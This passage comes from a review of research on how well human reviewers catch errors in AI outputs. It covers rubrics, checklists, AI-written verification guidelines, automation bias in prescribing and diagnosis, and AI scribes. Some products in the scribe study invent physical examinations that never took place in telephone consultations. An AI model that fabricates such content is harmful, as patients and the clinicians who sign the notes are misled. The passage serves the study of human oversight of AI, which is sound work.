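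Two annotators scored each answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point in 30.7% of cases, and differed by two or more points in 17.1%. Some of the large differences may reflect carelessness, since they often involved annotators who gave several answers the same score after a very brief look, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer. But careful annotators could also disagree, because the questions included creative writing and brainstorming, where a good answer need not resemble the reference answer, and because an example of a 5 gives limited help in telling a 3 from a 4.

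The annotators agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best. That is encouraging for error detection, where reviewers need to recognise bad outputs but don't have to rank good ones. However, nobody scored the answers without the rubric, so the rubric could have reduced disagreement a lot even though this much remained.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, report agreement for each criterion. Two to five trained raters judged each of 631 German-language answers by economics and medical students. Agreement (alpha) was above 0.9 on some criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentioned a particular treatment, but close to zero on others. For example, alpha was 0.04 on whether an answer about saving energy reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one rater understood this seemingly easy yes-or-no question differently from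 the rest.

Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of 72 measures in medicine but only 5 of 31 in economics. Many of the medical criteria were about whether an answer contained a specific diagnosis, symptom or treatment, while the economics criteria covered qualities such as coherent argumentation. This is consistent with the idea that precise criteria produce more agreement. But the raters also differed, with doctoral students rating medicine and student assistants rating economics.

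Agreement on the overall score was higher than on most single criteria, with an alpha between 0.57 and 0.75 on all eight tasks. Raters didn't give this score themselves. The researchers calculated it by averaging the criteria, so opposite disagreements could cancel out. If one rater accepts an answer's argument but not its conclusion, and another accepts the conclusion but not the argument, their overall scores can be the same. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that people can recognise a good answer even when they disagree about what makes it good. An overall score may be good enough for a grade, but a caseworker who has to correct a refusal needs to know which part of it is wrong.

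On one economics task, their raters were unanimous on 93% of the answers when judging whether the student had made a serious attempt, yet alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all students had made one, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. All the disagreement was about the few answers that at least one rater rejected. Caseworkers who review a fairly accurate AI system could similarly agree on almost every decision but disagree about most of the wrong ones.

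### How reviewers can agree and be wrong

Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate. If two reviewers differ on a share q of yes-or-no cases that have right answers, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least q/2. In Röttger's definition group, two members differed on 27.5% of posts on average, so if each post had a right answer, the average member got at least about 14% wrong. In the guideline group this minimum was only about 3%, but the true error rate could be far higher if the group shared a mistake.

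Röttger's figures allow a rough comparison with earlier verdicts on the same 200 posts. The earlier annotators had, by majority vote, called 100 posts hateful and 100 not hateful. The guideline group's agreement and kappa imply that about 83% of its verdicts fell on one side, so at least a third must have contradicted the earlier majority. The earlier verdicts can't be treated as the correct answers, because the votes were close and the annotators had worked from a different definition. Still, each group could have reported a majority verdict on every post, even though the two sets of verdicts would have differed widely.

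A checklist can make reviewers agree perfectly while they all miss the same error. In a small example, two caseworkers each review the same ten refusals, four of which are wrong. The AI system miscalculated income in refusals 1 and 2 and used the wrong number of children in refusals 3 and 4. The office then introduces a checklist that covers only income.

| | First caseworker sends back | Second caseworker sends back | Kappa | Errors each one catches | Errors at least one catches |
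|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 0.38 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Income checklist | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With the checklist, kappa rises from 0.38 to 1, but neither caseworker catches more errors than before, and both now miss the wrong number of children every time. The office as a whole may be worse off. If it reopens every refusal that either caseworker sends back, it finds two of the four errors with the checklist, compared with three without it. It also loses a warning sign, because a disagreement about refusal 3 might have led somebody to check the number of children. Röttger and colleagues recommend acting on disagreement under written guidelines, since it means that somebody has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. This helps only with gaps in the guidelines that reviewers still disagree about.

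Revising a standard based only on disagreements can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the most disputed parts of a rubric for AI judges. On one dataset, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

Reviewers may agree on a correct verdict without having used the standard to reach it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) compared two pairs of annotators who used 12 guidelines to classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. One pair labelled each sentence directly, and reported that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied increasingly on their own criteria. The other pair selected the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers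 worked out the label from those selections.

The two pairs of annotators had similar levels of agreement on the labels. Alpha on the two halves of the material was 0.54 and 0.62 for the pair who gave labels, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the pair who selected guidelines. The second pair agreed less on which guidelines to select, with an alpha of 0.29 and 0.39. In 66 of the 115 cases where they selected different guidelines, their choices still led to the same label, so an ordinary agreement score would have counted those cases as agreement.

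With two people per method, the numbers are only illustrative. Having caseworkers select guidelines would let a benefits office see whether they send back a refusal for the same reason, which matters if somebody then has to correct it. It would also take longer, since the annotators who selected guidelines needed about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for those who only gave a label.

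## Experiments in which people review AI outputs containing known errors

The rating studies mostly measured agreement. Other researchers have planted errors in AI outputs, or had experts identify the incorrect ones, so they can count how many errors reviewers catch.

The most direct test of a written standard would give it to a random half of the reviewers and not to the rest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this form, but their written guidance was a procedure that listed things to look up and didn't describe what would make an answer correct.

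Three other experiments gave every reviewer the same material to check against. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had experts assess an AI's ratings of teaching videos. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave teachers a wrong mark that supposedly came from either an AI or a colleague. These experiments show what people miss when they have a standard, but not how much more they would miss without one.

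| Experiment | Reviewers | What they reviewed | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 freelancers | 48 answers from an AI, 12 of them wrong | The web, plus six AI-written guidelines per answer for half of the reviewers |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Ten figures, four or seven of them wrong | The source table and written rules, both on the screen |
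| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | An AI's scores for 12 videos, with 26 planted errors | The video, ten rubric criteria, the aims of the course and a profile of the intended student |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 Greek teachers | One wrong mark each | A list showing which of the student's five answers were right |

### AI-written guidelines on what to verify

Recchia and colleagues study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight, so they chose subjects that few of their participants knew: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability that each was correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model much less capable than today's models, and revised their estimate. They then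 researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

All participants knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. The guideline group also saw six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer and labelled high, medium or low priority.

Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them, not a significant difference. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the guidelines are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point, or half a question. After roughly 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting all 48 of the AI's answers, which would have scored 75%.

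They could still have caught some errors. A participant who rejected four of the 12 wrong answers and five of the 36 correct ones would score 73%, with a d′ of about 0.65, while one who accepted every answer would score 75% without catching any errors. The guidelines didn't help participants catch errors either, since the two groups had similar accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

In both groups, people were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. The guidelines seem to have made it slightly less helpful, because people who had them became just as confident in the wrong answers as people who didn't, but less confident in the right ones. This comparison was exploratory, so the result may not hold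 up.

The guidelines did most harm among the first 67 participants, who scored 72% with them and 74% without, a significant difference. Among the remaining 39, the figures were 75% and 74%. The researchers changed several things between these two waves. The second wave could earn $15 for every correct answer and had explicit permission to research for longer than 20 minutes. The first wave also had to start the 20-minute timer before reading the question, so reading the six guidelines cut into their research time, while the second wave started the timer afterwards. Any of these changes could explain why the harm disappeared, but so could chance, because the second wave was small.

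A general reminder that the AI could be wrong didn't protect these participants from its errors. In another experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received information about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports, which may differ from what people caught, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. A warning gives people a reason to check the AI's output, but unlike a written standard, it doesn't give them criteria for judging it.

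### What the guidelines left out

One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences were identical except that the first used *klaku* and the second used *krixa*. The AI chose the first because it took *klaku* to mean "cry" and *krixa* to mean "scream".

The two high-priority guidelines were to look up the exact meanings of those words, which is sensible. The two medium-priority ones were to check the Lojban for "At the funeral, I" and for "can only". Both phrases appear in both options, so checking them could not favour one option over the other. The fifth guideline was to look for a translation better than either, which did not help participants choose between the two, and the sixth was about idioms and nuances in general. Recchia and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to include only questions that could help to decide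 between the two options, but at least three of the six could not.

Experts in each subject judged whether each guideline for the 12 wrong answers was likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Every wrong answer had at least one useful guideline, but on average only 39% of the guidelines were useful. The figure was 55% for those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority. By subject, it ranged from four of 18 guidelines in Lojban to ten of 18 in surgery. Someone who divided 20 minutes equally among six guidelines would typically have spent about eight minutes on the useful ones.

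Even better guidelines might have failed, given how some participants used the ones they had. In a shorter 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote explanations from participants who had become more confident in a wrong answer. One had used all the suggested questions, found nothing that contradicted the AI, and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Another compared the result of each guideline with the AI's answer, reasoning that a mismatch would reveal an error, and found no mismatch.

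A search that finds nothing against an answer is evidence for it, though often very weak evidence. Reviewers who gave such searches their proper weight would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. These participants became more confident in them, so they were reading too much into finding no contradiction.

The guidelines made that mistake easy to make, because they listed facts to confirm without explaining what those facts together had to establish. A legal argument can cite a real exception to the rule against hearsay evidence, describe it correctly, and still apply it to a case it doesn't cover. A reviewer who confirms each statement separately will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer needs a criterion, such as the conditions evidence must meet for the exception to apply.

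The researchers also tried automating this kind of fact-by-fact check. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, break its answers into separate facts, used web searches to test each one, and asked the model for a final verdict based on the results. This method did no better than models that answered the questions directly. Both models are now old, so this result is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

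These participants missed errors partly because they lacked a useful standard and partly because of how they used the one they had. The experiment is good evidence against having a model tell non-experts how to check its work. It doesn't show whether guidelines written by experts would help, and it didn't test criteria for a correct answer. To test such criteria, the experiment could have given a third group the text of the relevant legal rule or a page of Lojban grammar. That group should have caught more of the 12 errors if non-experts mainly lack criteria, but not if they mainly lack the knowledge to apply them.

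### Reviewing with and without the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same 48 questions without seeing the AI's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 43 and 42 questions right, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got only 24 and 28. The group was tiny and wasn't randomly assigned, so it may just have included some unusual people. But the results fit the idea that seeing an AI's answer first moves reviewers' accuracy closer to the AI's, raising weak researchers' scores and lowering strong researchers' scores.

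In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people read tips on how to cross-examine an AI, then each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 instead of researching them on the web. Half of them had only the conversation, and they were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The other half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and they were right 73% of the time. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate where the AI was wrong. An argument for the other answer may therefore help a reviewer check the AI's answer.

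These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6. They suspect that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This approach works only as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

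### Rules and a source table on the same screen

Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had much better material to check against. On each screen they saw a table from a company's report and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from its suppliers. Rules for deciding appeared at the bottom of the screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The researchers had written the supposed AI figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task.

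| Error in the figure | What a reviewer has to do to catch it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | Compare the figure with the table | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or scope | Check the row and column as well | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks one of the rules | Understand the rules and apply them | 31% |

Untrained people who were given a reference answer caught most of the errors they could find by comparing the output directly with it. They did far worse on errors that required applying the rules, even though the rules were on the same screen and had been covered in a tutorial. They caught fewer than half of those errors, which is worse than random guessing, so they must have had some reason to accept the figures.

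The table may have supplied that reason. For example, if a figure covers only one country's operations, a reviewer who finds the same number in the right row and column may feel that the check is finished, even though only the rule about covering the whole company would reveal the problem. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office could confirm that a payment appears in the bank records without asking whether it counts as income.

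The rules also had at least one gap. One of the AI's figures, from a BlackBerry report, was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it. To recognise it as correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, using either the electricity contracts they have signed or the local grid. The example screen in the paper defines Scope 2 only as "emissions from purchased electricity", so a reviewer couldn't use that definition to decide which of two Scope 2 figures to accept.

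People therefore had difficulty using the standard to catch errors that broke a rule. They may have ignored the rules or read them without understanding them, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference to performance, which suggests that people didn't understand the rules, although the bonus was only £0.75. Higher pay did make people accept fewer wrong answers in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but extra effort helps more with tracing a route through a maze, which anyone can do, than with applying a rule that the person doesn't understand.

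Since everyone saw the rules, it's also possible that the 31% would have been even lower without them. Beck and colleagues could have tested this by removing the rules from half of the screens.

### Criteria without the facts behind them

EduPanel, the AI system in Dong and colleagues' experiment, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, topic coverage and whether the pace suits the intended student. The 12 experts scored the same videos on the same ten criteria, first on their own and then with access to the AI's scores and reasons. In the second round, they rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. All the experts worked with the criteria, but Dong and colleagues don't report whether they saw the full rubric's descriptions of what each score means or only the names of the criteria.

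The researchers planted errors by moving AI scores up or down by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had altered any scores. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging a score, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the scores that were about right. At these rates, the experts could tell bad scores from good ones moderately well (d′ = 1.13) but were reluctant to object (response bias c = 0.72). People reviewing 1,000 decisions with 100 errors at the same rates would catch 44 errors and send back 90 correct decisions.

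The experts caught larger errors more often. They flagged 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off, an error that put the score at the wrong end of the scale.

These were also errors that a careful viewer could have verified. The researchers had dropped planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, along with cases where the experts' scores gave no clear answer. Real errors are often harder to verify. One video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake. Factual accuracy was one of the experts' criteria, but to catch this error they also needed a reference answer, such as a textbook page on meiosis.

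The criteria also left a lot of room for interpretation. Agreement among the experts was low in the first round (alpha = 0.38), so a planted score that one expert considered obviously wrong could look defensible to another. The correct scores were therefore hard to determine, and a single researcher settled them after seeing the experts' scores and the AI's comments, which could have favoured the AI. However, when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own first-round scores as the reference, the experts appeared almost equally able to distinguish planted errors from good scores.

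### Noticing an error and correcting it

Dong and colleagues report that experts often recognised a faulty AI score but rarely changed their own. The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right.

The experts revised about 66 of 312 ratings (21%), and leaving the rest unchanged was mostly not a failure to act. They had already recorded their own scores, so an expert who started with a good score and then saw a bad one from the AI was right to change nothing. Only about 11 of the revisions moved towards the planted error and away from the correct score. Recording a score first may have protected the experts, although the study had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also recorded a view first, but they knew so little about the questions that they had less reason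 to stick to it.

In most real reviews, the AI's decision stands unless the reviewer changes it, so correcting an error takes more work than accepting it. To test the effect of this extra work, Beck and colleagues had half of their participants only mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. Participants who had to enter corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

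The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging without lowering d′. If a caseworker has to write a full justification whenever she sends back a refusal, she will probably send back fewer and let some wrong ones stand. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct what the first flags, so that nobody can save themselves work by accepting an error.

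People's attitudes to AI also affected how readily they rejected figures. Those who had been more sceptical of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and rejected more correct figures. They were also more accurate overall, but the test favoured suspicion because four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. In an office where one decision in ten is wrong, rejecting every decision would score 10%, and milder suspicion could also do more harm than good.

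Goulas and colleagues came closest to testing only whether reviewers would act on an error they could easily find. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers could work out the fair grade by doubling the number of right answers. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own grade.

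Many of the teachers didn't arrive at the fair grade. In the harsh version, accepting the 5 would have left them 3 points away from it. Teachers who thought the 5 came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. In the lenient version, the gap was 1.9 points with a colleague's label and 1.8 with an AI's, which is not a significant difference.

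The AI label mattered only when the suggested mark was too low, and it accounted for a small part of the total error. Some of the rest may have come from teachers staying close to the 5 simply because they had seen it. Other teachers may have disagreed with the standard. The list showed which answers were right but didn't require teachers to weight them equally, and several teachers commented that grading should also take account of a student's circumstances. Nobody graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes.

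Different ideas of a fair grade can't explain the label's effect, though, because teachers in the two groups saw identical work. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent, based on ratings the teachers gave after grading. The teachers may have given those ratings partly to justify their grades. The label's effect was clearest among humanities teachers, at about half a point, and close to zero among science and mathematics teachers. This difference is uncertain, but it would make sense if people defer more readily in subjects where they are used to grading by judgement.

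This matters for a benefits office because a wrongful refusal also errs on the harsh side. A caseworker could have every fact needed to overturn the refusal and still let it stand because the system that made it seems strict and competent. The teachers who left the mark too low may have failed to add up the right answers, or they may have added them up and deferred to the AI anyway. Asking them to write down the total before grading would have shown which.

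## Clinical studies: drug references, diagnostic checklists and record review

Electronic prescribing software can log what people look up as well as what they decide, so studies of it can partly distinguish people who never consult a standard from those who consult it and still defer to the machine. Randomised studies in medicine have also tested checklists, but usually with clinicians making their own decisions rather than reviewing a machine's.

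### A drug reference one click away

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines in a simulated hospital system. Each of the nine scenarios gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest.

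The system gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios and correctly warned about the dangerous medicine in another third. In the remaining third, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. This was conventional alert software, not a modern AI system, but the students were in much the same position as a reviewer deciding when to overrule an AI.

The students' written standard was the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, which they could open from the prescribing screen or from the alert. The researchers had checked that its entries contained enough information to identify every error. They told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check them in the handbook, and that the handbook took precedence if the two disagreed.

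Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. They withheld the safe medicine in 7% of scenarios without alerts and 64% with a false warning. So when the alerts were wrong, students withheld the safe medicine almost three times as often as the dangerous one. This gives a d′ of about −1.1 for those two medicines, where 0 would mean that students couldn't tell them apart.

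Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera then used the log to see which handbook entries the students had opened (*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, 2019). They left out the scenarios in which students were interrupted as part of the original experiment.

| Medicine | Opened its entry | Wrong decision after opening it | Wrong decision without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
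| Dangerous, no alerts in use | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Dangerous, correct alert | 44% | 8% | 9% |
| Dangerous, alerts in use but silent | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe, false alert | 49% | 46% | 83% |

(The last two rows have the same error rates by coincidence.)

Students looked up a medicine about half the time when they had no alerts or when an alert flagged it. When alerts were switched on but none flagged the medicine, they looked it up in only 15% of scenarios, seemingly because they took the lack of an alert to mean there was no problem. The same could happen in a benefits office if an AI system highlights doubtful entries in a file and caseworkers stop checking the rest.

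The alerts worked like an incomplete checklist, so the coverage model applies. Without alerts, students caught 53% of the dangerous medicines. With alerts, they caught 92% of those the system flagged and 23% of those it missed. On these figures, alerts raise the overall hit rate only if they cover more than about 44% of the errors. The break-even point may be lower, because whenever the system missed a dangerous medicine, it also falsely flagged another one. Students who withheld the falsely flagged medicine may have stopped looking because they thought they had solved the problem. No scenario had a missed alert without a false one, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

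Students who opened the right entry made far fewer mistakes, but they chose whether to open it, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspected something. Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely causes errors. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If students with wrong alerts had opened the entry for the dangerous medicine as often as they did without alerts, and opening it had helped them as much as the table suggests, they would still have missed about 65% of the dangerous medicines. They actually missed 77% with wrong alerts and 47% without alerts.

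Students often opened the right entry and still made the mistake. They did so in 17 of the 37 scenarios in which they looked up a dangerous medicine that the alerts had missed, and in 51 of the 111 in which they looked up a safe medicine with a false alert. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". The log doesn't record which lines the students read, so some may have closed the entry before they reached the warning, and others may have read it without connecting it to a detail in the patient's history. Beck and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with rules on the same screen as the figures they were checking.

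Students who caught the dangerous medicine spent only slightly more of their time in the handbook (28%) than those who missed it (25%). In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed it reported less mental effort, which suggests they processed what they saw less thoroughly.

All 120 students had the handbook in every scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have made without it. They were also inexperienced, the patients were fictional, and the alerts failed far more often than any hospital would tolerate. The results do show that a good standard, a link to it and an instruction to use it were not enough to prevent errors, even together. Lyell and colleagues add that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including prompts to verify, had little success.

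### Lists of diagnoses and reminders about bias

The students had to decide to open the handbook, whereas a checklist puts its items in front of the reader. Researchers have tried two main kinds of checklist on clinicians making a diagnosis. Content checklists list things to consider or examine, such as the possible causes of breathlessness or the features of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Debiasing checklists cover the clinician's own thinking, and one includes the question "is this a patient I don't like?"

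In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed 14 tests of whether diagnostic checklists reduce errors. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. The more rigorous designs had less favourable results. Four of the five studies that compared results before and after a checklist found a significant gain, but only two of the six randomised trials did. Clinicians in a before-and-after study may correct some mistakes just because they look at the case again.

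| Checklist | Design | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for reading an ECG, with a pause to reconsider | Randomised | 27% of errors corrected | 4% |
| X-ray guide with commonly missed findings | Randomised | 50% of abnormalities found, on X-rays with several | 42% |
| Possible causes of the patient's symptom | Before and after | 67% of diagnoses right | 60% |
| Steps for examining the heart | Before and after | 51% of diagnoses right | 46% |
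| Debiasing mnemonic (threat, what else, evidence, disposition) | Not fully randomised | 18.5 points out of 50 | 12.5 points |

The ECG trial is the most relevant to oversight, because it measured how many existing errors people corrected. Sibbald and colleagues ran this trial, the heart examination study and two other favourable studies of an ECG checklist, so much of the positive evidence comes from one group. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), they report that the relative benefit of checking a diagnosis against a checklist is similar at all levels of expertise. Some content checklists don't help, however. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainee surgeons who used lists of possible diagnoses made about as many errors as those who didn't.

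The evidence for debiasing checklists is weaker. The mnemonic in the table raised scores in a test with five cases, but a similar study with ten cases found no improvement. Al-Khafaji and colleagues also found that checklists with concrete tasks, such as measuring the intervals on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while those aimed at the doctor's thinking did so in four of ten. That comparison doesn't fully separate checklists that supply medical content from those that warn about bias, since the "thinking" category includes lists of possible diagnoses and some checklists fall into both groups. But it makes sense that a warning about bias would help less. A reminder to keep an open mind does little for a doctor who has never considered a blood clot in the lung, whereas a list of diagnoses can name it.

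Whether the list contains the right answer also matters. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 medical tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same but also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the six patients. These students knew that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

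| | Right diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List that left it out | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The prompt made no significant difference. The list helped a lot when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than without a list, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for the difficulty of the cases, the true effect could be anything from 15 percentage points worse to 9 points better.

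With the accuracy figures, the coverage model gives a break-even coverage of about 19%. This rises to about 39% if the harm from an incomplete list is at the worst end of that range. Across all patients, most lists of common causes would exceed both figures. The danger is for patients with rare conditions, which are less likely to be on the list and harder to diagnose without one.

The diagnoses that students wrote down hint at how an incomplete list misleads. Students whose list left out the right diagnosis thought of it themselves for 66% of patients, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. But once they had thought of it, they seem to have chosen it less often, about 65% of the time compared with 77%. (This assumes that every correct final diagnosis was among those they had written down.) With so few cases, this difference may not be real. If it is, the list made the wrong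 diagnoses on it more attractive rather than stopping students from thinking of others.

Both versions of the list raised the students' confidence significantly, by about 10 points after adjustment. The students ordered about the same number of tests in every group, so the increase didn't come from having more evidence. A caseworker with an incomplete checklist might likewise miss an error and feel surer that there was none.

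The evidence is mixed on whether lists help only with hard cases. Kämmer and colleagues found that the benefit wasn't restricted to difficult patients. Shimizu and colleagues, whose study of possible causes is in the earlier table, found a benefit only in difficult cases. We would expect Shimizu's result if lists work as reminders, since clinicians already think of the right diagnosis in easy cases. The results may differ because Kämmer's Berlin students, who had two years of training left, found even typical cases hard. Their accuracy ranged from 28% for the hardest patient to 91% for the easiest.

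### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A reviewer can also decide on an answer before seeing the AI's. This needs no list, so it has no gaps in coverage, and it should make the reviewer less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. A random half saw the AI's answer first. The other half classified each recording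 alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had formed a view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the answer first. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had expected the opposite. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, the gap is too uncertain to show that forming a view first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

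The participants who answered alone first stayed about as accurate at hearing the difference unaided throughout. From the second block onwards, their unaided answers were more accurate than the ones they gave after seeing the AI's advice, so they were abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. As the AI disagreed with them more often, many apparently concluded that the mistakes were their own. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

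This differs from Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which experts who had already scored a teaching video rarely moved towards a planted error. Those experts could point to what the teacher had said or done. A participant who thought they heard a murmur had only that impression as a reason to disagree with a system whose reported accuracy was 96%. A written description of what distinguishes a murmur, or a reference recording, might have given them better reason to overrule it. The murmur experiment can't confirm this, because all participants had the same short definition of "abnormal".

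In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. The mismatch may have confused participants as well as warned them. Fatigue may also have contributed, because the blocks always came in the same order.

### How the standard changes the count of errors

Researchers knew the correct answers for the heart sounds and the prescriptions in advance, but someone who reviews patient records often has to decide first what counts as an error. Reviewers can check a record against listed criteria, which is called explicit review, or judge it as a whole, which is called implicit review. Explicit review should make reviewers more consistent, while implicit review can pick up problems that nobody thought to list.

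Reviewers can use the same label for overall quality while applying very different standards. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that outlines tumours and organs on scans before radiotherapy. Studies often ask doctors whether an outline is "clinically acceptable", but the term has no agreed definition. On one three-point scale, an outline that needs minor edits is unacceptable, while on another study's four-point scale, an outline can be acceptable even if the doctor would like small edits. Two doctors using different scales could therefore see the same flaw and give opposite verdicts.

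A shared scale doesn't guarantee agreement either. *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, cites a study in which reviewers rated 220 emergency department notes twice on PDQI-9, a scale for medical note quality. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another group proposed a checklist for each consultation after finding that experts disagreed substantially about computer-generated notes.

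Fox and colleagues studied AI scribes, which draft the note of a consultation for a clinician to check and sign. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. AI models found 5,898 possible errors in the notes that seemed important enough to examine. Two other AI reviewers then compared each possible error with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. If they disagreed, a third model decided.

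Under that strict standard, 618 findings remained, and 31% of the notes contained at least one. Some were serious. For example, two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none was possible. In one of these calls, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't.

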